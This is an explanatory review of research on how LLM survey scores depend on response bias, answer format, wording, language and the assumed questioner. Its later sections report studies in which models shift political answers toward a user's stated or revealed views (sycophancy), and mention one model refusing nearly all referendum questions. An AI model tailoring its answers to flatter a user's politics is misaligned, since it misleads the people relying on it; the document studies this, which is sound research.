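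On the economic scale, about two-thirds of GPT-3.5's changes and 70% of Mistral's moved the model to the right. This could be an ideological shift, but it could also happen if writing an essay made the models more likely to disagree with any statement. Both models leaned left in multiple choice, so the economic statements they agreed with were probably mostly left-wing, and switching to disagreement on those would count as a move to the right. Free text doesn't remove this ambiguity as long as the prompt contains a statement that the model can accept or reject.

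### Separating a trait from a response bias

Survey researchers have long known that people differ in how they use a scale as well as in what they think. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read. This is a response bias, a tendency to pick one end of a scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the question. Researchers usually address this by mixing forward items, where a high rating indicates more of the trait, with reverse items, where it indicates less. A neuroticism questionnaire might include "I worry about things" as a forward item and "I keep my cool" as a reverse item.

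Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this idea to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 of them open and 10 proprietary. They model the answer of respondent i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ_i is the respondent's trait. The keying k_j is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The response bias b_i is positive for a respondent who favours high numbers and negative for one who favours low numbers, and ε_ij is noise. Over many items the noise averages out, so a respondent's mean answers should be

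forward items: F = θ + b

reverse items: R = 2m − θ + b

The trait pushes the two means in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. Solving the two equations gives an estimate of each:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model rates neuroticism items from 1 to 5, so the midpoint m is 3, and averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reverse items. Its ratings agree both that it worries and that it stays calm. The trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, which is close to the midpoint. The bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0, so the ratings are one point higher than the trait alone would produce. A tester who used only the forward items would report a neuroticism score of 4.2 and describe the model as anxious, while a tester who used only the reverse items would reverse-score them to 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 and describe it as calm.

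The same equations show what makes a whole group of respondents differ from one another. If people differ mainly in neuroticism, those who agree more that they worry will agree less that they keep their cool, so F and R will be negatively correlated. If they differ mainly in their taste for high numbers, F and R will rise and fall together, and the correlation will be positive. When trait and bias are independent, with variances σ_θ² and σ_b², the covariance is

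Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

Its sign shows which of the two varies more. With enough items for the noise to be negligible, the correlation ρ also gives the bias's share of the variance:

σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ)/2

Meyer and colleagues used a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had already answered. It measures five broad traits, and 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-scored. They used a system message to instruct each model to act as a respondent and output only a valid answer. They presented each item in a new conversation, with the temperature set to zero.

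| Trait | Correlation between F and R, people | Correlation between F and R, models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

The correlations have opposite signs for people and models on every trait. With these correlations in the last formula, response bias accounts for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but the models' correlations were still positive without those five, between +0.55 and +0.74.

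A questionnaire can look reliable even when bias produces most of the answers. Meyer and colleagues added 24 scales and tasks that measure willingness to take risks, some with no reverse items. When all or nearly all items ran in one direction, Cronbach's alpha for the models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which testers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, alpha fell to around zero or below. Across all 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse items and the models' consistency was −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people.

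This pattern also appeared in choices between two lotteries, as a preference for a particular label or position. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model biased toward the letter B will appear risk-seeking. Behavioural tasks therefore have the same problem as questionnaires unless the tester varies which option is the risky one.

For the open models, the researchers varied the method in several ways, including whether they read token probabilities or generated text. The link between reverse items and consistency held in all ten conditions, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. However, text generation was constrained, so the models could not decline to answer with either method. The two ways of reading a forced answer led to the same conclusion, but the comparison does not show what the models would have written freely.

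Reversing the whole rating scale didn't help either. If a model favours the first option, reversing the scale on every item shifts all its ratings together towards the other end. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale on only half the items, which nobody had tested when they wrote but which could separate the trait from this bias without rewriting the statements.

The source of the bias is unclear. Some of the 56 models favoured high numbers and others low ones, whereas all of them should favour agreement if they had learned to please people by agreeing with them. Random noise can't explain the bias either, because it was stable within each model, especially within a single questionnaire.

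Proprietary models, the most capable in the study, had less response bias than open ones. Their bias was about equal to the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Among open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones had slightly less bias, but the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. *Whose Side Are You On?* similarly found that larger models were no more consistent in their political stances, except in the DeepSeek family. It used multiple-choice answers for this comparison to rule out any influence from the judge.

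### Does this explain away political scores?

Meyer and colleagues' percentages describe differences between models. A trait that every model had to the same degree would add nothing to the variance, and response bias could then account for nearly all the remaining differences. The percentages therefore can't show that a lean shared by many models is an artefact. The models did cluster near the midpoint of each personality trait, so there was little sign of a strong shared trait. But all six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit scored on the political left.

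Response bias alone could shift those scores in either direction. A model that mildly agreed with every statement in the Political Compass would score +0.26, so a habit of agreeing can't produce a left-wing score. But Meyer and colleagues found biases in both directions, and a model that mildly disagreed with every statement would score −0.26. Strong disagreement with every statement would double that to about −0.52.

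A model that tended to disagree strongly with statements, whatever their politics, could get the mildest of the six models' scores, −0.42, but not the most left-wing, −1.23. To score −1.23, a model would have to respond differently to left-wing and right-wing statements. If testers published the answers to the two kinds of statement separately, readers could check whether each model does this.

Studies of topics other than personality and risk also find that answer format affects scores. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that trivial format changes altered how closely a model seemed to match a national culture. *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* treats stability under such changes as a basic requirement for a survey respondent. It provides a test set of 1,235 opinion questions, each with five reworded answer scales and six orders of the options.

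Reversing a question is a tougher test than rewording it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether various actions were wise, and estimated how strong the case for acting had to be before a model said yes. Under each of five rewordings that kept the direction of the question, at least 15 models came out as cautious. The researchers then reversed the question, for example by asking whether the action was unwise or a mistake. Only seven models kept the same tendency under all three reversed wordings. Five of them, including three Gemma models, said yes to 75% to 90% of the reversed questions and 19% to 36% of the original ones, so they were cautious both times. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B switched tendency under all three reversals. If the researchers had only reworded the question, these four models' preference for one answer would have looked like a stable attitude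 to risk.

A reversed question isn't always an exact opposite. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares two ways of reversing a question, replacing "approve" with "oppose" and rewriting the whole question, and points out that neither produces a perfect logical complement. Someone undecided about a tax could truthfully say that they neither approve of nor oppose it. Some answers that look inconsistent may therefore be reasonable responses to different questions. This probably explains little of Meyer and colleagues' result, since their correlations barely changed when they left out reverse items that contained a negation.

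*Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) tests models on policy questions that divide people within the same political camp, such as whether to use nuclear power or how the law should treat sex work. Each question puts two positions at opposite ends of a five-point scale, so a model can't support both, and the midpoint means indifference. Neither position naturally comes first. If they swap places, a model with a real preference should move its rating to the same distance from the midpoint on the other side.

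Both large and small models rarely chose neutrality and were often incoherent, but they agreed remarkably closely with each other on the issues where they did take stances. Response bias alone seems unlikely to produce that agreement, because Meyer and colleagues found that its direction varied between models. A model may have stable positions on some policies while its answers on others depend on the format, and an average over all the questions would hide this difference.

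### Formats that reverse the ranking

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing the answer format can change how models rank on gender bias, as well as their scores. The choice of format therefore matters even to someone who only wants to know which of several models is the least biased.

Three small open models answered 360 questions from a benchmark of social stereotypes. Half of the questions don't give enough information for an answer. A typical question of this kind describes a boy and a girl who stay behind after a maths lesson, and asks which of them is bad at maths. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The models answered in three formats. They chose from listed options that included "unknown", rated their agreement with a statement about one of the people, or wrote a free reply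 that a judge model matched to one of the options.

For these ambiguous questions, the bias score depends on how often a model names someone and how often its choice fits the stereotype:

score = share of replies that name someone × (2 × stereotyped share of those replies − 1)

The table gives Merzlyakova and colleagues' scores and the share of replies that named someone. The last column is calculated from these two figures using the formula. A score of 0 means no overall bias, and +100% means the model always picks the stereotyped person. With listed options, Mistral 7B had the highest score and Gemma 12B the lowest, but in free text the order of the models was reversed.

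| Model and format | Bias score | Replies that named someone | Stereotyped share of those replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, listed options | +16.4% | 36.5% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, free text | +1.4% | 2.5% | 78% |
| Llama 8B, listed options | +15.7% | 49.9% | 66% |
| Llama 8B, free text | +7.9% | 19.2% | 71% |
| Gemma 12B, listed options | +10.8% | 21.0% | 76% |
| Gemma 12B, free text | +9.2% | 33.7% | 64% |

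Mistral's score fell because it almost stopped naming anyone in free text. When it did name someone, its choice fitted the stereotype at least as often as before, although this is based on only about 90 replies. Gemma named people more often in free text, but its choices leaned less towards the stereotype. The ranking therefore reversed mainly because the format changed how often each model named someone. Whether Mistral is less biased in free text depends on whether bias is measured across all replies or only those that name someone.

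The order of the options also made a large difference. For questions that used words such as "man" and "woman", Mistral's score was +7.4% when "unknown" came first and the male option second. It rose to +30.7% when those two options changed places.

Gemma's average score on the rating scales was almost exactly zero, but about a quarter of its ratings on ambiguous questions strongly agreed with the stereotype. Equally extreme ratings in the other direction cancelled them out. A tester who looked only at the average would conclude that Gemma was neutral, even though it often gave extreme ratings in both directions without any information about the people to support them.

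The same models also answered 158 questions about gender from OpinionQA. When the models chose from listed options, Mistral's answers were the closest to the US public's and Gemma's were the furthest away. Rating scales reversed those two positions. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because the researchers had to average separate ratings of each option and rescale them into a distribution. It is also hard to change the format without changing the question, because a model can agree with two statements when it rates them separately but can't select both when it has to choose one.

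These results come from models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models may be less sensitive to the format. The free-text scores also depend on the judge, which labelled refusals, expressions of doubt and off-topic replies all as "unknown" and occasionally gave other replies that label by mistake. Mistral may therefore have taken a position slightly more often than the table suggests.

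A tester who needs listed options can check whether the list leaves out something the model would have said. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reran a tenth of its scenarios with "None of the above" as an extra option and let the models propose their own course of action. Eight models chose "None of the above" in 19% of replies about escalation and 39% of replies on other subjects. They chose it in 14 of 24 replies about arms control. But a listed option already covered some of their proposals for calming a crisis, so choosing "None of the above" didn't always mean that an option was missing.

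Among the replies that still picked a listed option, 77% matched the model's most common answer in the main run. It is hard to tell whether the extra option caused the other 23% to change without knowing how often the models change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Repeating the original prompt alongside the new one would show how often that happens. Testers could also report how often a model takes a side separately from which side it takes, so that a model that rarely takes a side doesn't get the same score as one that takes each side equally often.

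## Question wording and the way a case is told

If a set-up is inert, small changes to the question should not change the answer, but it isn't obvious which changes count as small. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' work, treats typos, extra line breaks and swapped synonyms as trivial edits that a reliable judge should ignore. It treats a full rephrasing as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test.

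Changes to a story about someone's conduct are harder to classify as neutral or not. If a narrator describes a quarrel with a flatmate, mentioning the weather shouldn't affect the model's judgment of who was in the wrong, but admitting to having lost their temper before might reasonably affect it. Retelling the quarrel in the third person falls somewhere between, because the events are the same but the account no longer comes from one of the people involved.

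### How often a model disagrees with itself

Testers often report a flip rate, the share of cases in which a model's verdict changes after an edit. A flip rate is only meaningful when compared with the noise floor, the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the model gets exactly the same text again. If the noise floor is 8%, an 8% flip rate after a typo is no evidence that the typo had any effect.

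To measure how much a model's answers vary between runs, a tester has to send the same cases repeatedly. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) does this for models that operate software tools. It runs a fixed set of 150 cases five times each, and separately tries four rewordings that should preserve the meaning. Because the cases stay the same, differences between runs can't come from one run having harder cases. However, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that averaging over runs reduces the noise in a model's answers but not the variation from the choice of questions.

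Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem and can disguise it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.52 under one wording and 0.48 under another, and "disagree" the rest. At a temperature of 1, the two wordings produce almost the same mix of answers. At zero, the model always agrees under the first wording and always disagrees under the second. Reruns then show no noise, and the wording seems to decide everything. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that as the temperature fell in the larger Gemma and Qwen models, their uncertainty about each answer shrank and their sensitivity to the prompt grew, while the sum of the two stayed roughly flat.

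### Retelling 2,939 quarrels

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the most thorough test of wording on moral questions. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models then judged the originals and the rewrites at a temperature of 0.4. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and found that all kept the core conflict.

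The rewrites fell into three families:

- Surface edits removed a sentence, changed an irrelevant detail or added one, such as a remark about the weather.
- Point-of-view edits either removed the Reddit vocabulary and kept the first person, or retold the story in the third person about "the main person".
- Persuasion edits added a sentence bearing on blame, for example that the narrator's friends thought they had overreacted.

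The table's second column gives the noise floor that van Nuenen and Sachdeva report. The third column is calculated from it, for reasons explained below.

| Model | Three runs not unanimous | Expected flips in one plain rerun | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
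| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits, with a flip rate of 7.5%, stay largely within the noise, while point-of-view edits clearly exceed it. The first conclusion probably understates how sensitive the models are to surface edits. The noise floor is the share of cases in which three runs of the original post were not unanimous, and the flip rate is the share in which a single run of the rewritten post differed from the majority of those three. Three runs have more chances to disagree than one, which raises the noise floor relative to the flip rate.

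If a model gives its usual verdict 95% of the time and one other verdict the rest, three runs fail to agree in 1 − 0.95³ − 0.05³, or about 14%, of attempts, but a fourth run differs from the majority only about 6% of the time. The fourth-run rate is the fair baseline, and with two possible verdicts it is always between a third and two-thirds of the reported rate. By that measure, surface edits changed more verdicts than a plain rerun would have in every model except DeepSeek. The excess is only a few percentage points, so the models mostly ignore trivial edits, but not entirely.

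The point-of-view result is well above the noise on either calculation, but it is less clear that point of view caused it. In the first-person version, the same person still tells the story, but the wording changes. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" The instructions to the judging model also changed, and labels such as "Not_At_Fault" replaced forum labels such as NTA ("Not the Asshole"). These changes alone flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. The six-point gap is a better guide to the effect of changing who tells the story, although the instructions also differed slightly between the two versions.

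Across all the rewrites, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all, which would matter to someone who wanted advice. Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone were the least stable, and verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable. Edits were also more likely to flip a model's verdict in cases where that verdict varied across reruns.

In one post, the narrator's girlfriend, who gets anxious after drinking caffeine, asked for a cup of Earl Grey, and the narrator questioned her choice. Three of the four models blamed no one, but all three blamed the narrator when the closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". This kind of self-justification was meant to lower the share of verdicts against the narrator, but it raised that share by 1.9 percentage points across the whole set.

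### Changing only the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then kept the stories the same and changed how they asked for a verdict. They had originally told the model to give a verdict and then an explanation. In one variant they asked for the explanation first, and in another they moved the instructions to the system prompt. In a third, they gave the model only the story, and another model sorted its free-form reply into one of the five categories.

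On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and putting the instructions in the system prompt changed 22.5%. The effect of the system prompt varied widely between models, from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1. The position of the instructions may not be the only cause, because the published system prompt also has shorter definitions of the labels.

In a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, verdicts from the structured protocols, which ask for a label, matched 67.6% of the time. Verdicts from all three variants, which include the free replies, matched only 35.7% of the time. Across the three protocols that ask for a label, including the original one, each model gave the same verdict every time on 59% to 68% of posts.

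The free replies are hard to classify. Two people who sorted a sample of them into the five categories agreed on 66.1%, which is only moderate agreement. The model that did the sorting matched one of them on 47.5% and the other on 55.9%, so some of the apparent flips must be sorting errors. The two people agreed on 88.7% when the question was simply whether a reply blamed the narrator. The direction of change is clear by that measure, since among free replies that reversed the original verdict on the narrator, 775 cleared the narrator and 100 blamed the narrator. A model that assigns blame when a tester asks for a label often gives sympathy and practical advice when nobody asks for a label.

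Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than any edit to the story. That comparison is difficult because they tested the protocols on a smaller sample with equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those were the most stable. Any change, or even a plain rerun, would therefore flip more verdicts in the smaller sample. Noise is still an unlikely explanation for GPT-4.1, whose verdicts almost never changed on a rerun of the full set, but 21% of them changed when the explanation came before the verdict.

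### Phrasing and irrelevant text in political tests

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, separated the effect of phrasing from that of generation settings. They gave the test to four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using ten phrasings of the instructions and two values for each of three settings, including temperature. Phrasing had a strong effect on economic scores and a less uniform one on social scores. The settings hardly mattered, except that the number of candidate answers the software keeps as it writes affected one model.

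These are tests of statistical significance, so they show that phrasing has a systematic effect, but not that the effect is large. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites a study in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance and phrasing under 2%. Both findings can be true, because if models' scores are far apart, phrasing can reliably shift each score without changing the models' order.

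Kamal and colleagues consider the sensitivity a reason to doubt the test because, they say, people don't change their responses when asked to "state your opinion" instead of "answer this question". But they tested only models, and presentation can affect people's choices too. *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people made more utilitarian choices when they read moral dilemmas in a foreign language.

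D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, report results for which a human parallel is harder to find. They put the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each statement in the Political Compass Test and had the model write its opinion freely. The articles were about household objects, musical genres and American presidents. For each article, they combined ten phrasings with four instructions that pressed the model to take a side, which gave 40 scores to compare with the 40 obtained without the paragraph.

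In a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a paragraph about tables moved the economic score 1.19 points to the right on a scale from −10 to +10. Paragraphs about bottles, cups and plates had effects of about one point. A paragraph about gospel music moved the social score 1.46 points in the authoritarian direction, while paragraphs about jazz, reggae and hip-hop had no significant effect. A paragraph about Donald Trump moved the economic score by 5.25 points. The model sometimes took on the role suggested by the text, as in a reply that began "As a sink (or basin, for our UK friends)".

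The main results come from a model whose tendency to refuse had been removed, because the ordinary version took no clear stance in about 35% of replies. The modified model's opinions did not always match the original's. In the two Mistral models that D'Avenia and Basile also tested, object paragraphs generally had little effect, though some musical ones did. Irrelevant text can move a score by about a point in some small models, but the results do not show that a paragraph about tables pushes every model to the right. Testers who put an unrelated preamble or earlier questions before an item should check whether the added text changes the score.

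### The language of the question

Translation changes every word of a question while trying to preserve its meaning. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) gives an example in which a model condemned some parents' ultimatum when it read the story in English but supported the parents when it read the same story in Chinese. The model gave more weight to equality in English and to loyalty in Chinese.

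How much the language of a question affects the answer depends heavily on the model. Barmettler put 48 Swiss referendum questions to nine models, using the government's texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh. The analysis covers eight of them, because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the questions in their short German form. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.8%. Llama 4 Maverick did so on 58.3% and Mistral Large on 50.0%. Llama's share of yes answers was 94% in Italian and 65% in German. Mistral's was 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

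Official translations make this a cleaner test than most, but Barmettler ran it at a temperature of zero, where almost anything can flip a nearly tied answer. Only Llama and Mistral showed statistically significant shifts between languages. GPT-5.4 might also have been consistent partly because it had memorized the results, which would let it give the same answers in any language. Its German answers matched the actual result in 97.9% of the votes.

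In their study of neutral passages, Amayuelas and colleagues found that, after a correction for sampling noise, changing the language moved the passages' position between the two sides of a topic by 0.284 units. Replacing a word with a synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved it by 0.163, and changing the model moved it by only 0.085. They used just one translation of each phrase, so the translator's choices may account for some of the language effect. Those choices could account for all of it only if changing the translation had a much larger effect than swapping the synonyms did.

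Most of the variation (88%) was among passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, because the figure was the same at a temperature of zero. But the earlier example with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 showed that using a temperature of zero can't separate the effect of wording from the model's uncertainty. The prompts also asked for different genres and different aspects of each topic, and the researchers estimate that prompts account for at most 45.3% of the variation among such passages. Variation this large is still a good reason not to judge a model's position from one passage.

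A model's answers change with the language of the question, but the evidence mostly suggests that the model is not adapting to the people who speak that language. Barmettler found no link between the models' shifts and the real voting gap between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared six languages and found that the values behind the models' judgments matched those of the corresponding communities only sparsely and inconsistently. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, changing the language typically moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point compass, with no simple divide between widely used languages and others.

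A model may give consistent results across languages in one set-up but not in another. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear shift for Qwen-2.5 between English, Spanish and French under neutral prompting, but shifts appeared when the researchers assigned the model an Argentine political identity.

### Could sensitivity be good judgment?

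People have good reason to listen differently to an account of a quarrel when it comes from someone involved. The narrator has an interest in the verdict, may have left things out, and reveals something by being defensive or sorry. A judge who ignored this would be consistent but would miss relevant evidence. On this view, a model that changes its verdict when the narration changes is using information that the tester wrongly treats as irrelevant.

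The argument works well for the persuasion edits. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator, and a model should be free to use it. The argument also applies partly to the third-person retellings, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept can subtly alter how intentional an act seems. Even the switch from "Am I the asshole?" to "Am I at fault?" changes the question a little, since someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault, but few people would call them an asshole.

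However, a model could respond to the way a case is told without using that information well. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a test in which a model judged the same conflicts from both sides and, in about 45% of cases, sided with whoever was telling the story. A listener who allowed for the narrator's interest should side with the narrator less often. Extra training made the model more decisive and slightly more willing to accept the user's framing, but it still sided with the narrator in 44% of cases.

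The defence does not apply to changes that add no information about the case, such as putting a paragraph about tables before a question on tax policy, or moving the instructions for judging a quarrel to the system prompt. Asking for the explanation before the verdict also adds no information, yet it changed more than a fifth of verdicts on unedited posts.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared two pairs of closely matched models and found that extended reasoning left most of the disagreement between protocols in place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols on 69.2% of posts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so on 61.3% of posts, and V3 on 58.6%. If the order mattered only because explaining first gives the model a chance to think, models that reason at length before answering should be much less affected by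 it. The results therefore give a tester little reason to treat the verdict from one protocol as the model's default and the others as distortions.

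## Who the model takes the questioner to be

A prompt with balanced wording can still favour one answer if the model takes the questioner to be someone who wants that answer. Language models often adapt their answers to the views they attribute to the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) traces this tendency to training, in which people rank a model's candidate answers and tend to prefer the ones that agree with their own views. The developer then trains the model to give the kind of answer that ranked highly.

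Survey researchers have similar problems with people. Respondents give different answers depending on who seems to be asking (interviewer effects) and shift their answers towards what society approves of (social desirability). In experiments, participants also pick up clues about the result the researcher expects (demand characteristics). A model can't see an interviewer, so it has to infer who is asking from the prompt. If "The rich are too highly taxed" comes with four lettered options and a request for one letter, the questioner is probably running a survey or a test.

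### Changing only the questioner

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether this inference affects measurements of political bias. They used the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts people into political types, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. They gave all the questions to six models with no preamble. They then repeated the two shorter question sets and the 500 panel questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans, changing only a sentence about who was asking. One version was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another replaced the identity with "a progressive Democrat". They collected 30,990 responses in total.

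For the panel questions, they compared each answer with those of real Democrats and Republicans. The measure, called the Wasserstein distance, is the shift along the scale that Santurkar and colleagues used to compare models with the public. If a question has k options in order, and F(i) is the share of answers that fall in the first i options, the distance between the model M and a group G is

distance = [ |F_M(1) − F_G(1)| + … + |F_M(k−1) − F_G(k−1)| ] / (k − 1)

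A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible gap. The main experiment took one answer per question, so all of the model's share sits on a single option. Suppose that 50% of Democrats want to raise a tax, 30% want to keep it the same and 20% want to lower it, while the Republican figures are 20%, 40% and 40% (these numbers are invented). The distances are then:

| Model's answer | Distance to Democrats | Distance to Republicans |
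|---|---|---|
| Raise | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Keep the same | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Lower | 0.65 | 0.40 |

"Raise" counts as closer to Democrats and the other two answers as closer to Republicans. Törnberg and Schimmel report the share of questions on which each model was closer to Democrats. In a separate test on the 30 most partisan questions, the model first had to say which answer the questioner wanted to hear and then give its own.

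| Stated questioner | Answers closer to Democrats, range over six models | Model expects the questioner to want the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

On the Political Compass, the conservative sentence moved five of the six models past the midpoint to the right. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from −1.26 to +0.73. GPT-4o moved only from −1.12 to −0.50, staying left of the midpoint.

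The researchers also asked the models to describe the person most likely to be asking the default question. Of the 353 descriptions, 94% named a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the default prompt is not neutral, because it implies a questioner who expects a left-leaning answer. They also conclude that the usual audits partly measure how the model adapts its answers to that person.

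### Does the default questioner cause the left-wing lean?

The experiment clearly shows that a model's political score can depend on who the questioner claims to be. It is less clear that the lean in the default condition, where no questioner is described, comes from the model answering an assumed one. Törnberg and Schimmel's case for this rests largely on the conservative sentence having about eight times as much effect as the progressive one, as if the models were already answering a progressive by default.

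The figure of eight is fragile because it compares average distances, and the leftward shift was close to zero. The progressive sentence brought answers 0.010 closer to Democrats in the original run, but this shift disappeared in the average of four runs, while the conservative shift barely changed. A model can also move left without its distance to Democrats changing. In the invented example, a model that switches from "keep the same" to "raise" becomes much less like Republicans, but its distance to Democrats stays at 0.35.

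The shares of questions show a smaller asymmetry, which could be a ceiling effect, because a model that is already closer to Democrats on about three-quarters of the questions has less room to move left than right. Relative to the room available, the two effects are about the same size. Using the middle of each range in the table, the progressive sentence moved the share from 73.5% to 89%, which is 58% of the way to the maximum, and the conservative sentence moved it from 73.5% to 28.5%, which is 61% of the way to zero.

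Törnberg and Schimmel accept that there may be a ceiling, and use it to argue against a rival explanation in which models resist conservative cues. The models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for a conservative questioner, with a correlation of 0.80. But the shift is measured from the default score, so some correlation would appear automatically, and there are only six models. The same pattern would also appear if a model had a left-wing lean of its own, adapted to users who state their politics, and assumed nothing about anyone else's.

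The models' reports about the questioner are more direct evidence, but they may not show what causes the answers. A model that leans left for other reasons might rate its own answer as the sensible one and so predict that the questioner wants it too. Törnberg and Schimmel treat the reports as evidence of how a model interprets the prompt, not of the computation behind its answer. The reports are also hard to reconcile with each other. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed the default questioner at 3.9 on average, almost exactly in the centre. It isn't obvious why a centrist would want the Democratic answer three-quarters of the time.

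In another condition, the questioner claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI. This changed each model's share of Democratic answers by no more than five points, with no consistent direction. If the models already assume that an academic is asking, being told so should make no difference. But the result would be the same if the questioner's identity affected the answers only when the questioner had obvious politics.

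Replacing the academic with someone else is a better test, and Törnberg and Schimmel tried this on the 30 most partisan questions. When the questioner was a student doing civics homework, the average distance to Democrats hardly changed. It rose by 0.035 for an "ordinary American" and 0.032 for a retiree, compared with 0.469 for a conservative Republican. If the models leaned Democratic mostly to accommodate an academic, the lean should have shrunk more for a retiree. Individual models varied, with GPT-5's distance rising from 0.172 to 0.315 for the ordinary American and DeepSeek-R1 moving slightly closer to Democrats. The ordinary American and the retiree both mentioned a survey, so the models may still have been answering as if to a pollster.

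The partisan sentences are also ambiguous. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the questioner, but a model could read it as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel think this probably accounts for some of the effect. Two other versions avoid the ambiguity by introducing the questioner as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or at the progressive Center for American Progress. These versions produced smaller shifts with the same asymmetry, so the models do seem to adjust their answers to the questioner to some extent.

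It is therefore still unclear whether the default prompt is balanced. The lean persisted with every questioner whose politics weren't stated, which suggests that guesses about the questioner explain only part of the lean in most of these models. Törnberg and Schimmel don't claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone could specify one, since any wording may suggest who is asking.

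### Users who reveal their views in conversation

People rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot as conservative Republicans. In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users instead revealed their opinions over several messages before asking a question, then pressed twice for a direct answer. The 7,500 conversations covered six AI systems and five topics: abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. Two models from different developers scored the answers, counting an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing a position.

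The table shows the results for abortion, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The last column gives the lowest and highest averages among five kinds of user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and leaves out refusals.

| System | Refusals when the user revealed nothing | Refusals overall | Average position, by kind of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
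| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
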